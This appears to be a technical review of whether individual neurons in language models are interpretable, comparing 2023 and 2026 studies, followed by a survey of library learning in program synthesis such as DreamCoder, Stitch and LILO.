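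OpenAI automated the same job in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 read passages that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to guess the neuron's activation on each token of other passages. The score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. About 1.7 per cent of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons scored above 0.7 on the most generous measure, which included passages chosen because they activated the neuron strongly. A correlation of 0.7 means the explanation accounts for about half the variance in the neuron's activation.

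Both results depended on how well somebody could describe a neuron from the text that activated it. A low score could mean that the neuron had no simple role, that GPT-4 failed to spot the role, or that the role was clearer from the neuron's effect on the model's output.

### Gated neurons and their two poles

Many newer language models, including Llama and Qwen, use gated neurons. Such a neuron takes two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and a value u, and multiplies them after passing the gate through a function called SiLU:

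a = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ).

SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones towards zero. The gate therefore mostly controls whether the neuron is active, and the value controls the sign:

| Gate g | Value u | Activation a |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −1 | −2 | 0.54 |
| −5 | −2 | 0.07 |

The neuron then adds a × w to the residual stream, where w is a fixed vector learned in training. A strongly negative activation adds a vector pointing opposite to w, which can have a very different effect. Researchers call the positive and negative sides of a neuron its poles.

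*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that makes the token "John" more likely both in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This effect comes from the neuron's negative activations, the only ones that occur with the gate open. An earlier automatic description, based on the text that activates the neuron, doesn't mention John. Someone who compared the two activating texts would probably call the neuron a mixture of unrelated concepts.

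Counting poles separately gives a different percentage from counting whole neurons. If 90 per cent of poles have one function each, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then about 81 per cent of neurons have one function at each pole, and most of those would have two functions in all. GPT-2's neurons cut off nearly all negative values, so they have only one pole worth describing. A percentage of neurons in GPT-2 is therefore not quite comparable to a percentage of poles in Qwen.

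### A grammar circuit made of neurons

A narrower question is whether circuits made of neurons are compact, regardless of what each neuron means. Arora and colleagues tested this on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to prefer "have" to "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs of singular and plural sentences to rank units by their estimated effect on this preference, and kept the highest-ranked ones as the circuit. They then set the other units of that kind to their average activations and measured how much of the preference remained on 40 new pairs. They also disabled the circuit to see whether the preference disappeared.

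Earlier comparisons between SAE latents and "neurons" often used the entries of an MLP block's output vector, which the block's second matrix produces by mixing the neurons together. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons themselves, the circuits were about 100 times smaller. They suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which favors computations that line up with individual neurons. Nothing comparable favors computations that line up with the entries of the output vector.

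SAE latents still gave somewhat smaller circuits until the researchers also changed how they estimated each unit's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the model's sensitivity at several points between two inputs and can be noisy in deep networks. The replacement, RelP, freezes parts of the nonlinear steps at their current values and makes a single backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the preference almost perfectly, and the gap between neurons and SAE latents closed.

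The model, the sentences and the final test were the same throughout, so this is unusually clean evidence that neurons are better units of explanation than they had seemed. But a small circuit isn't necessarily easy to interpret. The researchers also tested questions that require the model to get from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small groups of neurons for individual steps, such as city to state, and could change the model's answer by steering them.

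### The estimate of 90 per cent

Cammarata made the broadest claim in October 2026, in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7 per cent figure and had helped find some of the best-known examples of neurons with unrelated functions. The essay argues that researchers, including Cammarata, misread those examples.

A neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on Cammarata's essay, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape they share. In another case, a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons, as if it were being stored there for later use. Cammarata found that no later part of the network uses that combination.

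InceptionV1's last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. When Cammarata retrained the network with later architectural improvements but kept its size and training data the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. Smaller networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, we would instead expect a small network to combine unrelated concepts in the same neuron.

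From preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

The offshoots are central to the argument. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later in training the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Such a neuron looks like a mixture of spelling and meaning if researchers examine it only at the end of training. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalisation and says it explains most of the remaining neurons that seem to mix concepts.

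A person can invent a chain of associations between almost any two concepts, so it is easy to apply this idea too generously. The order of events in training is a better test. If "diy" appears before "do it yourself" in the training record, the link is more than an explanation invented afterwards. Researchers could strengthen the test by asking a judge to predict a neuron's next offshoot from an early stage of training, and comparing the result with guesses for a randomly chosen neuron.

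### Predicting activations from a description

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, provided more systematic evidence a month later. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026) studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few small MLPs, called experts, from a much larger set.

Tigges and colleagues ranked the neurons in the chosen experts by how strongly they activated on each token, kept the strongest 320 of 4,096, and set the other 92.2 per cent to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9 per cent, so they could concentrate on strong activations. They report that most of a neuron's influence comes from the top and bottom 3 per cent of its range.

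Next they asked what each neuron does, and treated similarity among its activating texts as secondary. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons had caused it and which later ones it affected. They then grouped similar traces into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron was mainly about Colorado and had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team accepts that some neurons do have several unrelated roles.

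Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the team tested in three ways. A judge model that saw only the description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description, they repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. A model could also use the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

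The first test is fairly easy, since random text will seldom mention Colorado. If a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of a thousand, a judge who is wrong 5 per cent of the time would pick out about 50 wrong passages for each right one. The simulation is much more convincing because it uses the description inside the model and measures the effect. The synthetic text is also good evidence, since a description that only summarised known examples would give little help in writing text that activates the neuron more strongly than they do.

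These descriptions are also longer and more flexible than a single concept. A description with two modes is in effect an OR, and like the formulas of Mu and Andreas, it can fit better simply because of that flexibility. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) also split a neuron's activations into groups and describe each group separately, but they do so to capture the several distinct concepts that they believe neurons in language models commonly respond to. The two teams use similar procedures but make nearly opposite main claims, which suggests that part of this dispute is about how many groups a neuron may have and still be called interpretable.

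### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap instead judged neurons by the vector each one adds to the residual stream, and read that vector's meaning with a tool called the J-lens. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

The new standard only rules out adding unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could add one concept through its positive pole and an unrelated one through its negative pole and still pass, because the two never occur together. The same neuron would fail the older standard, which required all the activating texts to have something in common. The new standard is reasonable for explaining what a neuron contributed to a particular answer, but it is less useful for finding one label that holds for every input.

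Shone and Dunlap also addressed two other objections to using neurons as units of explanation. They found that neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers, so researchers may not have to learn a new vocabulary for each layer. On the objection that facts are spread over many neurons, they agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but found that those neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact.

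*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests whether neurons chosen by their activating text and their outputs are useful. These neurons were generally better at detecting harmful text than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results are respectable given that selecting the neurons required no training, and they depend much less than the other figures on what counts as one concept.

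### A smaller share but a larger number

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned the claim that only a few neurons matter at a time, pointing out that the 92.2 per cent figure came from one model. The study repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, counting how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent.

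In all four families of ordinary, or dense, models, the share fell as models grew. In Gemma 3 it went from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the largest Gemma 3 model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number it needed still rose about twentyfold:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
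| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Even the model that Goodfire had tested looked less sparse when more of its neurons were counted. Besides the experts that the router chooses, it has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues had left it out. With the shared expert included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. If all the neurons are ranked together, 12 per cent are enough.

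Neurons in a mixture-of-experts model may also seem more selective than they are, because each one receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective within those groups, so much of the selectivity there came from the sorting. inneratom-ai didn't run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

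The large counts are consistent with the 200 neurons that were enough for verb agreement because the tests differed. Arora and colleagues needed to preserve only the difference between a singular and a plural verb, and they set the remaining neurons to their averages, which keep whatever all the sentences have in common. The larger figures come from setting the rest to zero and requiring the model to predict all kinds of text almost as well as before. Somebody with a narrow question may therefore need to read only a few hundred neurons, while a full account of one prediction by a large model could involve hundreds of thousands.

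These counts may be too high. A strong activation isn't always an important one, so ranking neurons by their effect on the output might reduce the number needed. The budget is also a percentage of the loss, which makes it stricter in absolute terms for better models. A 2.9 per cent rise is 0.087 for a small model with a loss of 3, but only 0.058 for a larger model with a loss of 2. Neither point seems likely to account for a twentyfold increase. However, the study measures how many neurons a model needs, and a model could need many neurons that each have one clear function.

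### Which text, which threshold and what counts as one job

Any description of a neuron is based on a sample of text, and a different sample can suggest a different meaning, as happened with the directions in BERT. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) raises this concern about the Goodfire results, asking which documents they came from. The author proposes using harder material, such as patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense strings, system prompts, and attempts to bypass safety training. People most need explanations in these situations because they don't already know what the model will do.

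The post also suggests that we should learn more about the model's behaviour from an explanation than from reading the prompt. A neuron that responds to Colorado when the prompt mentions Colorado doesn't meet this standard by itself. The neurons a model uses to infer a state from a city come closer, because the state need not appear in the prompt.

Cammarata concedes that the 90 per cent figure depends on the threshold for weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and one for Donald Trump responds weakly to people around him. In Cammarata's experience, counting weak activations mostly adds related concepts. In small samples restricted to strong activations, about 97 per cent of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. That is a looser standard than having one main function, so the two figures measure different things.

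Defining what counts as "one job" for a neuron is harder than setting any threshold. For example, Llama 3.1 8B uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Each neuron has at least four jobs if we group them by topic, but if we group them by computation, it has only one, which is to help work out a sum within a particular period. Tigges and colleagues would group by computation, and there are good reasons for that, but it gives researchers a second way to find a single job in a neuron. To avoid grouping uses together just because they hope to find a single job, researchers could choose the rule before looking at the neuron, or have independent judges apply the same rule to random directions.

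Cammarata answers that a single score matters less than why things share a neuron. That seems right as a research priority, although the 90 per cent figure is the part of the essay that others can most easily check. Critics quoted in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* were harsher. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that the field has yet to explain even 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. Hilton's objection would stand even if every neuron had a correct label, because the labels wouldn't explain how so many neurons work together.

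Neurons also cover only part of a transformer. The residual stream and the attention heads have no neurons in this sense and may store information differently. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that a well-trained network close to its full capacity probably compresses concepts into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Linsefors reasons that the residual stream needs compression more, and that compressing everywhere would create too much interference. If so, researchers might need neurons for one part of the network and learned directions for another. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* reports that neither neurons nor learned features fully meet its two criteria for a basic unit, which are explaining the model's activity accurately and keeping a clear meaning across different texts.

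### What changed between 2023 and 2026

Set side by side, the headline figures have very little in common:

| Study | Network | What was described | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | one-layer language model | neurons | human rater's rubric | median of 0 out of 14 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL | neurons | correlation above 0.7 between predicted and real activations | about 1.7% |
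| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | poles | one main job | about 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | strong activations of neurons | judge tells activating passages from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Shone and Dunlap | open language models | neurons' outputs | two unrelated concepts at once | about 1% or fewer |

The move from 1.7 to 90 per cent therefore doesn't measure how much the vocabulary improved. Some narrower comparisons do separate the causes, and in these the language or the method was at fault. Mu and Andreas changed only the rules for combining concepts, and the fit rose by 68 per cent from a very low start. The work on verb agreement kept the same model but changed the units and the method of ranking them, and the supposed advantage of SAE latents disappeared. Describing the "John" neuron by its inputs missed a simple description of its output.

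InceptionV1 became readable when it was retrained with a changed architecture, so some of its old neurons may really have been messier. For the Titanic neuron, the fault was in the describing tool. It used only earlier text, so it did not detect that several "unrelated" activations came just before the word "boat".

Because the weights of GPT-2 XL are public, researchers could directly test what explains the reversal. They could have the 2026 agents describe the same neurons that GPT-4 described in 2023, and score the results with the old correlation measure. If the share of neurons scoring above 0.7 stayed near 1.7 per cent, the newer networks or the newer standards would have to explain most of the reversal. If it rose sharply, better descriptions would explain much of it. inneratom-ai has announced a related study that will label neurons to test the 90 per cent figure.

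## How program synthesis learns its own primitives

Researchers who extract programs from networks have had to supply operations such as "find the previous token", which a list of readable neurons doesn't contain. The library for D-RASP, for example, was written by hand. Program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, can learn operations instead. In library learning, a system looks for fragments that recur across the programs it has written and adds them to its language as new primitives. Most of this work concerns programs that sort lists, edit text or draw pictures, not programs that describe neural networks.

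### Waking, abstraction and dreaming

DreamCoder (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known system for library learning. It starts with a base language and usually 100 to 200 tasks, each specified by a few examples. In one task, the examples are [1 2 3] → [2 4 6] and [4 3 4] → [8 6 8], and the system has to write a program that doubles every number in a list. DreamCoder then repeats three phases.

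During waking, the system takes a batch of tasks and tries to solve them in its current language. A neural network uses each task's examples to assign probabilities to programs, and the system tries the most probable programs first until time runs out. It keeps up to five solutions per task, preferring those that are short in the current language.

During abstraction, the system rewrites its solutions in many equivalent forms and looks for fragments they share. It adds to its library the fragment that most reduces the combined length of the library and the programs, and repeats this until no fragment reduces that length further.

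During dreaming, the system trains its neural network to predict solutions from examples. A few hundred tasks are too few for this, so it also assembles random programs from the new library, runs them to produce new tasks, and trains the network on those. As the library improves, the random programs come to resemble useful ones.

In an earlier version of the paper, Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, express the goal of the abstraction phase as a description length. The system looks for the library D that minimises

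L(D) + L(ρ₁ | D) + L(ρ₂ | D) + ... + L(ρₙ | D),

where L(D) is the length of the library's definitions and L(ρ | D) is the length of the shortest available rewriting of program ρ in that library. The length of a program is minus the logarithm of its probability in the language, so shorter programs are also more probable ones.

### When a new primitive pays for itself

Suppose ten programs have ten symbols each, and all of them contain the same six-symbol fragment. Without a new primitive, the total is 100 symbols. If the system defines the fragment once as a primitive, the definition takes six symbols. Each program then has five symbols, its four others and one that calls the primitive, so the total is 6 + 10 × 5 = 56.

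The same step increases the total length from 10 symbols to 11 if only one program contains the fragment, but reduces it from 20 to 16 if two programs do. In general, defining a fragment of s symbols that occurs n times saves n(s − 1) − s symbols, so a two-symbol fragment has to occur at least three times before defining it reduces the total length.

Shorter programs are also much easier to find. If the base language has 16 primitives and we ignore its grammar, there are about 1.1 trillion strings of ten symbols. With the new primitive, the system has 17 symbols, but the program is only five symbols long, and there are 1.4 million strings of that length. However, a primitive that a program doesn't use makes that program harder to find. Adding 100 useless primitives to the original 16 would multiply the number of ten-symbol strings by 400 million. The neural network reduces this problem by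 ruling out most primitives at each step.

After six rounds of learning, DreamCoder took less than ten minutes to find a program that sorts a list. The program uses five function calls and, in effect, takes the nth largest number for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learned primitive for "nth largest" calls other learned primitives, including one for the maximum. In the base language, the same program has 32 calls and is very hard to read. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for it would take more than 10⁷² years.

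### One fragment written in several ways

In the worked example, all ten programs contain the fragment in the same form. If five of them contained it in a different order, a system that compared only text would find two fragments with five uses each. Defining both would take 12 + 10 × 5 = 62 symbols instead of 56, and the language would have two names for one operation. If the fragment had a different form in every program, the system would find nothing to share, and the total would stay at 100.

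DreamCoder rewrites programs before comparing them. One program doubled every number in a list, and another subtracted 1 from every number. Both checked whether the list was empty, changed the first number, and repeated the process on the rest of the list. But the step that changed the number differed between the programs and was in the middle of the code, so the parts they shared did not form one continuous piece. After DreamCoder moved that step into a separate function, the remaining code was identical in both programs. It was the standard operation `map`, which applies a function to every item in a list.

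Each of these programs had about 10¹⁴ possible rewritings. DreamCoder stores them in a graph that shares their common parts, so a million nodes are enough. It also limits how many rewriting steps it considers, normally to three.

The rewriting also follows only one kind of rule, which reverses the substitution of arguments into a function, so it doesn't use the rules of arithmetic. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of 2 × 8 and 7 × 2. Both double a number, but a system can find "multiply by two" in both only if somebody has given it the rule that the order of multiplication doesn't matter.

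### What DreamCoder learned

Ellis and colleagues tested the system in eight domains, with very different starting languages:

| Domain | Task | Starting primitives include |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | turn one list of numbers into another | `map`, `fold`, arithmetic, a test for primes |
| Text editing | change strings as in the examples | list operations, characters, fixed strings |
| Graphics | draw a given picture | pen movements, loops, angles |
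| Block towers | build a given tower | hand movements, loops |
| Text patterns | find the pattern behind prices or phone numbers | symbols such as "any digit" |
| Formulas | fit a curve | arithmetic, adjustable constants |
| Physics | find 60 laws and identities from data | `map`, `fold`, arithmetic |
| Basic programming | solve 20 introductory exercises | 12 primitives from 1959 Lisp, and recursion |

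In the first six domains, the researchers also tested versions without library learning or without the neural network that guides the search. The full system always did at least as well as the best alternative. The difference was greatest for graphics and towers, where it solved nearly all the new tasks and neither reduced version ever solved more than 60 per cent.

Systems with deeper libraries, in which primitives call other learned primitives, also tended to solve more tasks (a correlation of 0.79). This is weaker evidence that depth helps, because libraries get deeper during training, while the neural network also improves. Some learned primitives were hard to name. The graphics library included recognisable routines for polygons and spirals, but also curves that the researchers considered less interpretable, although the system used them in many drawings.

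DreamCoder started the physics test without vectors or any other physical concepts. It first learned vector operations such as the inner product, then a general form for inverse-square laws, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. It found 93.3 per cent of the laws in its best run and averaged 84.3 per cent over five runs. EC², an earlier system with simpler refactoring, averaged 81.1 per cent over three runs, so most of this success didn't depend on DreamCoder's improvements. The researchers also helped by expressing physical constants in Planck units, where many equal 1 and drop out of the equations.

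The basic programming exercises tested whether the system could learn the list operations it had been given in other tests. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved all 20 exercises. It first learned `fold`, which combines the items of a list into one result, and then `unfold`, which builds a list from a starting value. It defined the other recursive operations, including `map`, in terms of these two. This is good evidence that a system can learn primitives that programmers would otherwise supply, if its base language already includes recursion.

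### A faster search for shared fragments

DreamCoder's refactoring needs too much time and memory for large collections of long programs. Stitch, the system that Bowers and colleagues introduced, builds candidate fragments directly instead. For example, these three expressions share a pattern:

3 + (2 + 4) × 2, 3 + 4 × (3 + x), and 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1)).

Stitch starts with an empty slot and fills it in step by step, reaching "3 + ?" and then "3 + α × β", which fits all three. Filling in a slot makes a fragment more specific, so it can never fit in more places than before. This lets Stitch skip most of the search. If the places where "3 + ?" fits contain only 40 symbols in total, no completion of "3 + ?" can save more than 40. If Stitch has already found a fragment that saves 50, it can discard all those completions at once.

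Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's library learner and used about a hundredth of the memory, while compressing programs about as well or better. It processed collections of a few hundred programs, averaging 76 to 189 symbols each, in seconds or minutes. Even the simplest of these collections was too large for DreamCoder's learner.

Some of this speed comes from leaving out refactoring. Stitch compares programs as they are written, so it can miss shared fragments that rewriting them would reveal. Bowers and colleagues suggest applying a few rewriting rules before running Stitch, since a few steps often reveal a shared fragment.

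### Language models and the names of primitives

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) combines Stitch with language models. A language model reads a description of each task and proposes programs, and a slower search in the style of DreamCoder looks for others. Stitch then extracts shared fragments, and a language model gives each one a name and a short description.

In text editing, for example, Stitch extracted an expression that matches "a", "e", "i", "o" or "u", and the language model named it `vowel_regex`. LILO could then express a consonant as "not `vowel_regex`". A search for the set of vowels through all combinations of five letters would have covered about 12 million possibilities, but the language model already had the concept of a vowel.

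Grand and colleagues compared LILO with versions that lacked some of its parts. These are the average shares of new tasks solved over three runs:

| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Graphics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with task descriptions | 43.9% | 94.5% | 28.5% |
| Language model | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model and search | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
| Language model and unnamed library | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
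| Language model and named library | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| LILO | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

LILO had the highest average in all three domains, but in two of them it beat the same language model and search without a library by less than one percentage point. In graphics it gained 11 points, but its results had a standard deviation of 22 points between runs.

Unnamed primitives made the language model worse at all three kinds of task. When the primitives had names, it recovered part of the loss in text editing and questions about scenes, but still did no better than without a library. Some names were misleading. For example, one drawing routine was described as doubling a length that stayed constant. So a primitive can shorten every program in a collection and still make the programs harder to use, because description length doesn't measure the effort of working out what the primitive does.

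A second experiment gives stronger evidence for the learned libraries. The researchers froze each library, removed the language model, and ran the same search for the same amount of time with each library. With only the base language, the search solved 22.0 per cent of text-editing tasks, 29.1 per cent of questions about scenes and 0.9 per cent of graphics tasks. With LILO's library, it solved 64.3, 92.6 and 41.1 per cent. Only the vocabulary differed, so the learned primitives made solutions easier for the search to find.

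### Libraries with almost no reuse

Other researchers have asked language models to write their own libraries for mathematics. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined two such systems with reported accuracy gains and found that they almost never reused a library entry.

LEGO-Prover turns informal proofs into formal ones that a computer can check and stores lemmas for later use. According to its published records, it learned over 20,000 lemmas. Only 1,233 of them appeared in the prompts for successful final attempts, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. TroVE writes Python programs to answer mathematics questions. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran it on 3,201 questions, it learned 15 functions and reused them successfully three times.

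With reuse disabled, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer problem in a small test of 12 problems. TroVE did better without reuse in three of the four subjects tested, probably because it could spend all its attempts on fresh solutions and choose the most common answer.

A lemma might still help as an example to adapt, even if no later proof copies it exactly. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) tested this by measuring how much of each lemma's text reappeared in the proofs. LEGO-Prover did adapt lemmas from its prompts, but these were no more likely than other lemmas to reappear in two different solutions. Each attempt also used roughly 6 to 14 times as much computation as an attempt by a simpler method with no library. In the largest test with GPT-4o, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3 per cent of problems and the simpler method solved 23.1 per cent when both had the same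 number of attempts. With equal computing budgets, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8 per cent and the simpler method 23.1 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs.

These studies show that higher accuracy doesn't prove that a system has learned useful primitives. This criticism applies less to DreamCoder and Stitch, which choose primitives by how much they compress a collection of programs. A lemma used in only one proof would increase the total length, as in the example where 10 symbols became 11, so nearly all of LEGO-Prover's lemmas would have failed by that standard.

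The choice of problems may also explain the lack of reuse, since library learning can't find shared structure when tasks have little in common. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that the questions given to TroVE were too varied, and that standard Python libraries already covered most of what they shared. DreamCoder's tasks came from narrow domains chosen so that the same fragments would be useful again.

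### Compressing past tasks or future ones

A fragment that has appeared only once may still be worth defining as a primitive if more tasks will need it. In the earlier example, defining it after one program raises the total length from 10 symbols to 11. If three similar programs follow, the total for all four is 26 symbols with the primitive and 40 without it. A system that counts only past programs would not define the primitive until it had seen the second program.

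*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people anticipate future tasks in this way. Sixty participants built black-and-white patterns on a grid from simple shapes and operations such as adding, inverting and reflecting. They could save any intermediate pattern as a "helper" for later tasks.

In one experiment, each new pattern extended an earlier one, so compressing past solutions was a good strategy. In the other, the patterns came in groups of four. The patterns in each group shared a hidden component and combined it with other shapes through the same four operations. Someone who noticed this could predict which components would be useful next.

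The researchers measured how much the most commonly saved helpers would compress the whole sequence of tasks, including those still to come. People came close to the best possible helpers in both experiments. An algorithm that compressed past solutions also came close in the first experiment but did worse in the second. People did better than GPT-5.2 in both, even when the model was given all the earlier tasks.

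This fits the idea that people choose abstractions for future use, but it doesn't show how. Hernandez Cano and colleagues didn't build a model that predicts future tasks, so they couldn't check whether it would choose abstractions similar to people's. Participants might have preferred simple or symmetrical shapes that happened to be useful later. The language models were meant to represent such preferences, but they may do so poorly. The researchers also combined the most popular helpers from all participants into a collection that could be better than a typical person's.

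### Learned operators and Schank's primitives

In 1972, Roger Schank proposed that sentences about events could be broken down into about eleven primitive actions. ATRANS is a transfer of possession, PTRANS a physical movement, and MTRANS a transfer of information. Posting a book to someone combines ATRANS and PTRANS. Critics considered the list arbitrary because Schank had chosen it by intuition. In *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?*, Balogh (2026) compared Schank's list with one learned by a method based on DreamCoder, which is an unusually direct test of learned primitives against fixed ones.

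Balogh represents an event by the facts it changes. "John gave Mary the book" removes the fact (John, has, book) and adds the fact (Mary, has, book). The system starts with four general operators, which add a fact, remove one, move one from one owner to another, or change a value. Describing John's gift with the "move" operator takes five units, one for the operator and four for John, Mary, "has" and the book. A learned operator with "has" built in takes four. Defining it takes five units, and each use saves one, so the savings equal the length of the definition after five uses.

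The learned list included equivalents of ATRANS, PTRANS, MTRANS and Schank's primitive for eating and drinking. It also distinguished giving from telling, because people no longer have a book after giving it away but still know a fact after passing it on. However, these events came from templates that Balogh had based largely on Schank's categories, so finding the same categories mainly shows that the algorithm works.

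Balogh then used two collections of everyday events, ATOMIC and GLUCOSE. The table gives the average number of bits per event and, in brackets, the share of events that Schank's list could describe. The other two lists could describe every event.

| Events | Four starting operators | Schank's list | Learned list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from templates | 30.9 | 30.1 (81%) | 27.6 |
| 2,000 from ATOMIC | 35.7 | 35.7 (9.9%) | 35.0 |
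| 2,000 from GLUCOSE | 33.6 | 38.9 (31.3%) | 32.2 |
| 400 from ATOMIC, not used in learning | 29.7 | 27.6 (10.2%) | 29.6 |

Balogh concludes that compression recovers some of Schank's primitives and adds important ones that Schank missed, especially for wants and feelings. Schank's list is plausibly of little use for describing feelings, but the rest of the evidence is weak.

The four starting operators already covered everything, so the learned list's perfect coverage didn't come from learning. Schank's list was also at a disadvantage because Balogh's version included only 7 of its 11 primitives. The new operators for wants and feelings closely follow how Balogh prepared the data. ATOMIC already labels what people want and how they react. Balogh's conversion program turned those labels into facts containing "wants" and "feels", and the algorithm then found that these words were common.

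In the test on new events, which is the most relevant one, Schank's list needed the fewest bits per event, although it could describe only a tenth of the events. This suggests that the scoring gave only a small penalty for leaving an event unexplained, so the comparison is weak evidence about which list is better. The learned list needed just 0.1 fewer bits per event than the four operators it started from. Balogh also reports that a list learned from GLUCOSE transferred well to ATOMIC, needing 35.7 bits per event instead of 35.0. But the four starting operators also needed 35.7 bits, so the transferred list had no measurable advantage over them.

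A fairer test would use Schank's full list and events encoded by people who had seen neither list. It would also need a scoring rule that always gives a worse score for failing to explain an event than for explaining it.

### What researchers still choose

Learning primitives reduces the number that researchers have to write by hand, but the result still depends on their other choices, including the base language. When Balogh started with two operators instead of four, the learned list for the template events took 26.4 bits per event instead of 27.4. For universal languages, the invariance theorem limits how much the choice of base language can change description length, but not how much it can change the difficulty of search. With 16 primitives, a program that is five symbols longer is about a million times harder to find, and a system can learn fragments only from solutions it finds.

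Researchers also select the tasks. Ellis and colleagues recommend mixing easy and difficult problems from one domain, so that primitives learned from the easy ones help with the difficult ones. This works well if someone already knows which problems belong together and which are easy.

Researchers must make further decisions about the cost function. In DreamCoder, an adjustable number sets how heavily a library is penalized for its length. A higher value gives fewer primitives and longer programs. Stitch assigns a separate cost to each kind of symbol, including the slots in a fragment. Researchers must also decide whether to compress only past programs or to include predicted future ones.

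Even with the same base language and tasks, the search method can change which primitives a system learns. On the 20 programming exercises, DreamCoder built a library of 11 functions based on `fold` and `unfold`. EC², which uses simpler refactoring, built 14 functions that were more specialised, and it couldn't solve the hardest exercises. Hernandez Cano and colleagues prove that choosing the single best helper function is NP-complete even for very simple programs, which means no known method can solve every large case quickly. Better computers therefore won't necessarily remove the difference between systems, and researchers will often have to accept a library that is good but not the best.

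## Learning the primitives from networks

DreamCoder found `map` and `fold` by compressing programs it had written. To learn primitives from neural networks in the same way, researchers would need a collection of explanations to compress. They would also have to decide how much of the explanation language to learn and how much to fix in advance.

### Atoms, combinations and forms

Suppose a network places the seven days of the week around a circle. A method that learns only atoms, the smallest units of a language, might return one direction for each day. A method that also learns combinations could group the seven directions together. But neither could describe the step from one day to the next as a rotation unless it also learned the form of the explanation.

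| What the method learns | Examples | What researchers still fix |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | neurons; D-RASP with its hand-written library | the primitives and the rules |
| Atoms | sparse autoencoders; parameter decomposition, which splits weights into simple parts | how atoms combine |
| Combinations | library learning; clustering of weight parts | the base language and the measure of length |
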